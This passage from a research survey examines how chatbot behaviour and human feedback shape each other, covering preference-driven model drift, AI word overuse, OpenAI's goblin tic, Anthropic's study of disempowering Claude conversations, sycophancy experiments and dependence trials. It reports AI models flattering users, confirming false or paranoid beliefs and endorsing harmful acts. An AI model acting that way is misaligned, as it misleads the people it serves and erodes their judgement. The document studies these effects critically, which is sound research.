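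In their model, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much she likes it. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a chatbot writes in two styles, A and B, and shows each user two answers. A user who sees one of each picks A two times out of three. If A's share of the outputs is $p$, its share of the picks is

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac23=p+\tfrac13\,p(1-p).$$

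The first term covers users who see two A answers, and the second covers those who see one of each. Starting from an even split, A's share rises to 58%, 66%, 74%, 80% and 86% over five rounds. The increase shrinks as A's share grows, because it depends on $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the two styles are equally common.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $r_*$ is the highest reward that any output can get, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

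$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where the variance measures how much the outputs still differ in appeal. Selection uses up this variety as it raises the average. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain. If several outputs share that reward, they keep their original proportions to one another, so variety survives only among things people like equally.

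When a person chooses from $K$ outputs, no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, so $K$ limits how fast the model can change. When $K$ is very large, each round has the same effect as RLHF with a KL coefficient of 1, and the effects compound over rounds as they did for flattery.

Adding text from the original source to each round limits the loss. In the example, if half of the training text always comes from the even mixture of styles, A's share settles at 58%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still rises above its starting level when original text is added. They also prove that the distance from the original source stays bounded if the selected outputs are a small enough part of the data. With four outputs to choose from, this guarantee requires that part to be less than a quarter.

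They also tried it on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a program selecting the pictures. When the program favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When it favoured pictures that it could classify confidently, whatever they showed, the proportions of the ten kinds still became steadily less equal, evidently because the program was more confident about some kinds than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly even, and the reward still improved for a while.

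Two later papers relax the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model from someone who selects outputs maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model.

Variety can also shrink without any selection. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and Corrêa and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 paper on it in *Nature* by Shumailov and others. Suppose one text in a thousand uses a certain rare expression, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 texts from the current one. There is a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that none of them contains the expression, leaving the next model no example to learn from. This kind of collapse removes rare things by chance, whether or not people like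 them, while selection can remove even a common style if people like another one slightly better.

The planning models did not collapse within ten generations, but Corrêa and colleagues leave open whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

### Raters and the word "delve"

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it overused certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) examined whether preference training was the cause. They compared a small Llama base model with its chat version, which had also gone through DPO. They gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The chat version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than once. Of the 32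 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI writing, the chat version used 28 more often than the base model did.

The chat version had also received other training, such as in following instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences. Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in such countries. Participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. After excluding careless participants and very fast answers, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

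Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% rate as highly significant. But their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices and there were only 30 pairs of abstracts. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero rather than from 50%, the rate expected by chance. The regression results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance can't be ruled out.

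Some individual words don't fit the explanation either. "Nuanced" had increased more than any other word in the chat version, yet people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward had removed all abstracts with "delve" because readers had turned against the word. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), recruited 201 people in India, who already showed signs of disliking it. People who have learned to associate these words with chatbots can't easily represent the raters who judged the first chatbots.

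It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that raters taught models these words. Some part of the chat version's training changed its vocabulary, and even a slight preference among raters could have been enough to cause this, as with flattery.

### From chatbots to scientific papers

The evidence that models changed written English is much stronger. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) analysed 1.19 million papers published between 2017 and 2025. It tracked 379 words whose use had risen sharply, taken from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). For each word, it extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many later papers would have contained the word without chatbots.

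In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Let $s$ be the share of abstracts that had help from a language model, $h$ the chance that a purely human abstract contains the word, and $a$ the chance that an assisted one does. The observed frequency is

$$q=(1-s)\,h+s\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{q-h}{a-h}\ge\frac{q-h}{1-h},$$

because $a$ can't be more than 1. For "these", the lower bound is $0.17/0.67$, or about 25%. Looking for any of a large set of words brings $a$ close to 1 and the bound close to the true share. With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of whole papers in December 2025 showed signs of assistance. A single edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count. The share for 2025 as a whole was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, so many authors were probably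 using chatbots to overcome a language barrier.

These estimates rely on a trend that stops three years before the latest papers. If scientists have picked up the words from reading, the method wrongly counts their own writing as assisted. If scientists now avoid the words, it undercounts assisted writing. Holzwarth and colleagues believe both effects are small compared with direct editing. Researchers can't check this from written text, because a word that a chatbot inserted looks the same as one the author chose.

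### Unscripted speech

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted speech, in which people have to find their own words. They compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after it. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but it appeared only a few dozen times in each period, so the increase could be due to chance. "Realm" and "crucial" became rarer.

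Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's podcast grew from about 21% of the words to 31%, which could account for some of the change. Many of the words they studied were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so they leave the cause open.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, address both problems with a far larger collection, whose revised version runs to April 2026. They used 824,634 podcast episodes that a trained classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mixture whose use had tracked that of "delve" before November 2022. Any later gap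 in use between "delve" and the mixture is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues found no rise when they repeated the analysis with invented release dates before the real one, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the increase.

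An experiment with 496 people suggests that a chatbot's word choices can change how people speak. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, but the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

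People stopped copying "delve" once it became notorious. Its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 35% below it in a sample of all categories. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than expected. GPT-5 also uses "delve" much less than OpenAI's earlier models did.

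The last link, from people's changed language back to a new model, is an inference. Anderson and colleagues raise it as a possibility, while Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training, as the original text did in the example with two styles. Neither group examined a training set or showed that a later model used a word more often because people had adopted it. The newer models use "delve" less than earlier ones did.

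### Goblins in GPT-5.5

A model's habits are easier to trace when they return through a company's own training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, the company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since that model's launch. The rate did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the main cause only after GPT-5.4, when the creatures had become even more common.

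"Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained Nerdy with a reward specific to that personality. When the company compared outputs for the same tasks, this reward scored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

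OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model didn't have those instructions. The same parameters produce every personality, so training that changes them for one can change the others.

The habit could also spread through training text, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI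 added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting that produced it and pass into a later model, but weaker evidence about how the habit is passed on. OpenAI does not report training GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, and because training began before the company found the cause, the old reward may have affected the new model directly.

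## What people approve of and what it does to them

A habit such as mentioning goblins is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it, but a woman whose chatbot wrongly takes her side in a quarrel with her sister will be pleased with the answer and may never learn that it was wrong. If her approval helps train the next version, that training benefits her only to the extent that she approves of what is good for her. In several studies, people gave higher ratings to conversations that might mislead them, or to advice that left them less willing to mend a quarrel. There is less evidence that retraining carries these preferences into real products.

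### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, and Sharma had led the 2023 study of sycophancy in the company's preference data.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In the quarrel, she might come to believe that her sister is a narcissist because Claude said so (reality distortion). She might let Claude decide whether her sister deserves forgiveness (value judgement distortion), or send a cold message written by Claude that she would never have written herself (action distortion).

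The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves. The reported rates therefore measure how often conversations were risky, and the share of those conversations that did harm is unknown.

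One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
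| Action | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. In roughly one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of reality distortion.

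When Claude misled users in these conversations, it usually did so by agreeing too emphatically with something they already suspected, such as that relatives or the authorities were watching them. The users then built on each confirmation. Claude rarely invented falsehoods outright. Most users who had adopted such a belief still held it when the conversation ended. Users who had sent messages Claude wrote often regretted it immediately.

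These rates are rough. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The model also made some odd mistakes, such as when it was meant to find users who treated Claude as a master and flagged conversations in which the user played the master. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for distortion that had actually occurred as a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice seldom come back to report it.

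They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

The new models may have contributed, but the increase took months instead of appearing as soon as they were released. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of ratings may have changed too. If a better model makes fewer plain errors, fewer people click thumbs-down on failed code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

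### How users and a reward model scored them

Across subjects, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. They also gave one more often than average to conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but much less often to those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements.

Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harms that people recognise. But the low scores for distorted actions are partly a result of how those actions were identified, since the main sign was the user's own regret. A user who has just told Claude that its message ruined her relationship is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

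The high scores are harder to interpret. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated it if the model had been more careful. The user may have liked the clear writing or the patience and put up with the flattery. Sharma and colleagues also say that many people may want to defer to somebody on some questions, which would make part of the approval a considered preference.

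The researchers then tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. A second model labelled the responses, and the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the sets grew. That share should have fallen if the reward model tended to score such answers lower than others, and risen if it favoured them, as users seemed to.

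The reward model offered little protection against disempowering answers, but it also did not push Claude towards the answers that users seemed to favour in their thumbs ratings. The prompts were artificial, and the labels were noisy enough that adding "but you know best" to the same advice could change its label. The definition of disempowerment is also open to dispute. It counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, but not a refusal or a request for consent, even though someone who asks a friend "was I unfair?" usually hopes for an answer.

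### Advice after a quarrel

An experiment can show what would have happened with a different answer, which conversation logs cannot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They then randomly assigned people to receive advice that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour.

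On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This probably means 48 percentage points more, or about 87%, since the chart shows differences from the human rate. The paper's headline figure of 49% looks like an average of the results for three collections of prompts (48, 51 and 47). The measure excludes answers that take no explicit side, which left only 885 of the 3,027 requests for a typical model.

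The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts were chosen because the community had said yes. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of flattery, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would also have favored the writer about half the time. The comparison with human advisers is more convincing. The third collection contained statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a side.

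In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read one reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsing advice compared with condemning advice, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
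|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read the endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9% more. A friendly tone did not change how they judged the conflict. Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of the advice, but the advice influenced them just as much.

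The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, which is the case that matters most for a product. They still wanted to return to the model that agreed with them, and they called it objective or fair about as often as others said the same of the critical model.

The comparison has a weakness. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for the live chat. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and immoral. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical model must sometimes have condemned people who had done little wrong. Some participants may have disliked it for being unfair, and would have liked an adviser who tactfully explained the sister's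 point of view.

The experiments had no neutral adviser either, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The experiments therefore show that the chatbot's verdict changed people's intentions, but not how much worse off a flattered user is than someone who asked nobody. They also ended after one conversation, so they did not measure whether people went on to apologise.

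### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A study of a single conversation can also miss effects that take time to develop, such as dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

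Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to chatbot use, and the time of year could explain both.

The differences between the groups were small too. Users of the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than text users who spent the same time chatting, and 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with a free choice of topic, but lowered dependence by 0.06. These results don't support the simple view that a more humanlike chatbot or a more intimate conversation makes people dependent.

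Even the apparent benefit of voice is uncertain, because the voices also changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so six minutes was typical for that voice but unusually long for text. Comparing people at equal durations therefore compares keener text users with more typical voice users, which alone could make voice look better.

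More worryingly, Fang and colleagues found that the people who used ChatGPT most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after allowing for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so a lonely month could have led someone to use ChatGPT more, and the starting scores would not capture that. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the two questions that the researchers registered in advance. Both concern the assigned voices and topics, not the amount of use.

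### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They used the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 70 billion parameters. Such a model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a list $v$ that makes the model seek a relationship with the user, and added it to the internal state $h$ in varying amounts:

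$$h' = h+\lambda v.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the model claimed feelings and experiences and showed great interest in the user. At $\lambda=-1$ it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

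| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The last two rows are null results, with intervals narrow enough to rule out average effects on health larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit faded over the month. Sharma and colleagues cite a similar result from another randomised trial, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

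What people liked also changed with time. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. A developer who collects ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will value warmth a month later. Participants were judging answers they had just read, as users do when they give a thumbs-up, so collecting the same kind of rating later could correct some of the error without any measure of well-being.

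This is the best evidence in these trials that people can come to appreciate a plainer chatbot, but it is only indirect evidence about frank advice, since a formal model may still agree with everything a user says. Participants also disliked too much warmth. The most popular setting was near $\lambda=0.5$, and Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28.

Some signs of attachment grew even as liking declined. People using the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness increased over the month. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but on average this share did not differ between the warm and cold versions.

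Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research the distinction between *liking* an experience and *wanting* to repeat it. They found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. By itself, that figure is little evidence of dependency, because about a quarter of participants would have shown the same combination if each person's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random.

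The difference between the groups is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people assigned to a relationship-seeking version than among those assigned to a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. When people also discussed emotional topics, the difference was one extra person in every 11. The first result needs repeating, because its test was one-sided and gave a p-value of 0.025. Showing the pattern does not amount to a clinical diagnosis.

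People who talked with a chatbot about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was a little better off. These last comparisons, which weren't randomised, suggest that a month of emotional conversation did no direct harm on average but may have taken the place of something more useful.

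### Biases that grow between people and AI

Exposure can change a person's judgement as well as her attachment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI systems increased people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the increase both to the AI systems amplifying biases and to how people perceive such systems.

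A simple calculation shows why both parts matter. Suppose a person's judgements lean in one direction by an amount $b$. An AI system trained on such judgements leans by $kb$, and the person moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. Her new bias is

$$b'=(1-\alpha)b+\alpha kb=b\,[1+\alpha(k-1)].$$

When a person talks to someone with the same bias, $k=1$, and her bias stays the same however much she trusts him. If an AI system doubles the bias ($k=2$) and she moves a fifth of the way toward its view, her bias grows by 20%. If she trusts the system completely, her bias doubles. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the stated source, endorsing advice had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser objective, which fits the role of trust here.

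The calculation covers one exchange. The process would repeat only if the system learned from the person's new judgements and she kept moving towards the system. Resistance could stop the process at any point, as it did with "delve".

### Who supplies the next round's feedback

Ratings reflect the preferences of only the people who give them. Users of Meta's assistant rarely gave hearts, and a few workers produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations with Claude differ from unrated ones and may include a disproportionate share of problematic ones.

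The imbalance can be large even if each rating is sincere. Let $n_g$ be a group's share of users, $c_g$ the number of conversations each member has, and $f_g$ the fraction of these that she rates. The group's share of all ratings is

$$\frac{n_g\,c_g\,f_g}{\sum_h n_h\,c_h\,f_h}.$$

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user spent about five times as long with ChatGPT as the average participant. If 5% of users held five times as many conversations as the others and were twice as likely to rate each one, they would supply 34% of the ratings. If heavy users are also the ones who grow dependent, the feedback over-represents the people whose approval is the poorest guide to their interests.

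Among the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so every day. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to do so. Ratings of emotional conversations will therefore tend to come from a minority, although the survey did not cover who rates answers.

People who leave supply no further ratings at all. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like to hear that they are right and half prefer frank criticism. The chatbot flatters everybody, and in each round 80% of the first half stay but only 60% of the second. After four rounds, those who like flattery make up

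$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.8^4+0.6^4}\approx 76\%$$

of the remaining users, though nobody's taste has changed. Participants who received endorsing advice from Cheng and colleagues did say they were more likely to return, but the researchers did not check whether they would. New users could also restore the balance.

These proportions affect whose values the ratings reflect, because groups differ in how much they favour agreement with invalid moral or personal claims, as Chatbot Arena's visitors and Anthropic's workers did. A developer can limit the influence of heavy users by counting each person equally instead of each click, but this cannot recover the opinions of people who have never rated anything. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem, since their standard for bad behaviour came mostly from Reddit users and they recruited only Americans for their experiments.

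### From approval to retraining

Suppose 5% of rated conversations distort a user's view of reality, and users give a thumbs-up to 80% of these but only 70% of the others. The distorting conversations then make up 5.7% of the positive examples and 3.4% of the negative ones. Training directly on these ratings would make such conversations somewhat more likely, so more of them would appear in the next round of feedback.

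Companies rarely train so directly on user feedback, and at Anthropic the link between users' ratings and the reward model's scores looks weak. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favour disempowering answers, even though users rated them more highly. Anthropic had also trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset users' preference for such answers. Ratings apparently did change OpenAI's product in the April 2025 update, but the company made several other changes at the same time.

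Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments can't test this, because the researchers produced the endorsing model by instruction. Kirk and colleagues set their models' warmth by changing internal numbers. Both methods isolate the effect of a chatbot's behaviour on people, but don't examine how the chatbot came to behave that way.

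The users who rewarded harmful advice, and whose feedback was used to retrain the model, were simulated. An experiment with real people would retrain one model on ratings given immediately and another on ratings given weeks later, assign users to the two models at random, and repeat this over several rounds. It would also have to measure what happened to the users, including those who stopped using the chatbot, because their ratings would be missing from both sets of ratings.

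## When deployment changes the preferences it measures

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable, and over a few months its users come to like this. Their ratings go up, and the next reward model correctly learns that they want more agreement than they did at the start. Retraining makes the chatbot more agreeable. The chatbot has helped set the standard by which its developer judges it, even though the raters made no mistakes and the data have no gaps. This makes an objective hard to specify across rounds, because each version may change what users consider a good answer.

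### Retraining towards a moving target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that appears once someone has deployed a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, one round of retraining picks the best model for the data that the current model has produced:

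$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces when deployed returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, which accounts for how the data changes with the model.

For example, suppose people who have never used a chatbot want an agreeableness of 1 on some scale, and people used to a level of $x$ want $1+0.6x$. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a coefficient for a real product. The loss is the squared gap between what users want and what they get, so each round sets the next version to what users want now:

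$$x_{t+1}=1+0.6\,x_t.$$

| Version | Level deployed | Level its users want | Measured gap | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 2.31 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Version 1 exactly matches what people would have wanted without the chatbot. Each later version is further from that level, but the measured gap shrinks, reaching zero at 2.5. A developer who tracked only this gap would conclude that retraining had worked perfectly.

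Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope changes as the data or the model change. The squared loss $(y-\theta)^2$ has slope $2(\theta-y)$, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The example's coefficient of 0.6 meets this condition. With a coefficient of 1.2, the levels would run 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, with each step larger than the last. In practice the growth would stop, at the latest when the chatbot agreed completely.

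Retraining can also cycle without ever settling. In another of their examples, the data flip from 1 to 0 once the model reaches 0.5, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Users might behave like this if they turned against any style that became too common, as some did with "delve".

In the agreeableness example, the stable point is also the performative optimum, but in other cases the optimum can be worse for users. Suppose a model predicts how likely a user is to choose the more agreeable of two answers. She would choose it 70% of the time without the model's influence, but a prediction above 50% raises that rate by one percentage point for every five points above 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches how often she then chooses the agreeable answer. The optimal prediction is 83%, although she then chooses that answer only 77% of the time. The overestimate lowers the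 average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because it makes her choices more predictable. These figures come from putting numbers into a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues.

Neither definition refers to people whom the model has not influenced. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework doesn't include the case where no model is deployed, so it can't define the effect of deployment. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) nonetheless calls stability a meaningful target for language models that learn from their own deployment. Stability is a reasonable target for a developer who wants a model to stay accurate after release, but it doesn't help her find out whether the release changed people for the worse.

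In repeated RLHF, the reward model corresponds to $\theta$ because it shapes the policy that generates the next answers to be labelled. Wolf and colleagues noted that the proof of convergence generally doesn't apply in this setting, even if the raters' tastes never change.

### Earlier, present or later preferences

Once a chatbot has changed what a user wants, its developer must decide which of her preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalises this choice by letting the reward depend on a person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

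Take a woman who at first wants frank comments on her work. Each week, the chatbot either reassures her constantly or stays frank. After a week of reassurance she wants more of it, and after a frank week she returns to her original preference. Her original self gives a week of reassurance a score of −1, her reassured self gives it +1, and both give a frank week 0. Over $n$ weeks, constant reassurance earns

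$$\underbrace{-n}_{\text{earlier self}},\qquad \underbrace{-1+(n-1)=n-2}_{\text{self of each week}},\qquad \underbrace{+n}_{\text{later self}},$$

while frankness always earns 0. If the developer trains for her earlier preferences, the chatbot never reassures her. If each week counts according to her preferences at the time, reassurance pays once the chatbot's training looks more than two weeks ahead. If her later preferences decide, it pays from the first week. Carroll and colleagues use the same structure for a man whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, after which he is glad of it.

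They compare eight possible objectives. Applied to this user, they have the following results.

| Preferences that count | What the chatbot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her earliest | Stays frank | Would hold her in the reassured state if she was already in it when training began |
| Those of each week, added up | Reassures her if training looks far enough ahead | Later approval outweighs her first objection |
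| Her final ones | Reassures her at once | Accepts any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Those of this week, ignoring the future | Doesn't start, but doesn't stop once she wants it | Misses slow harms and slow benefits |
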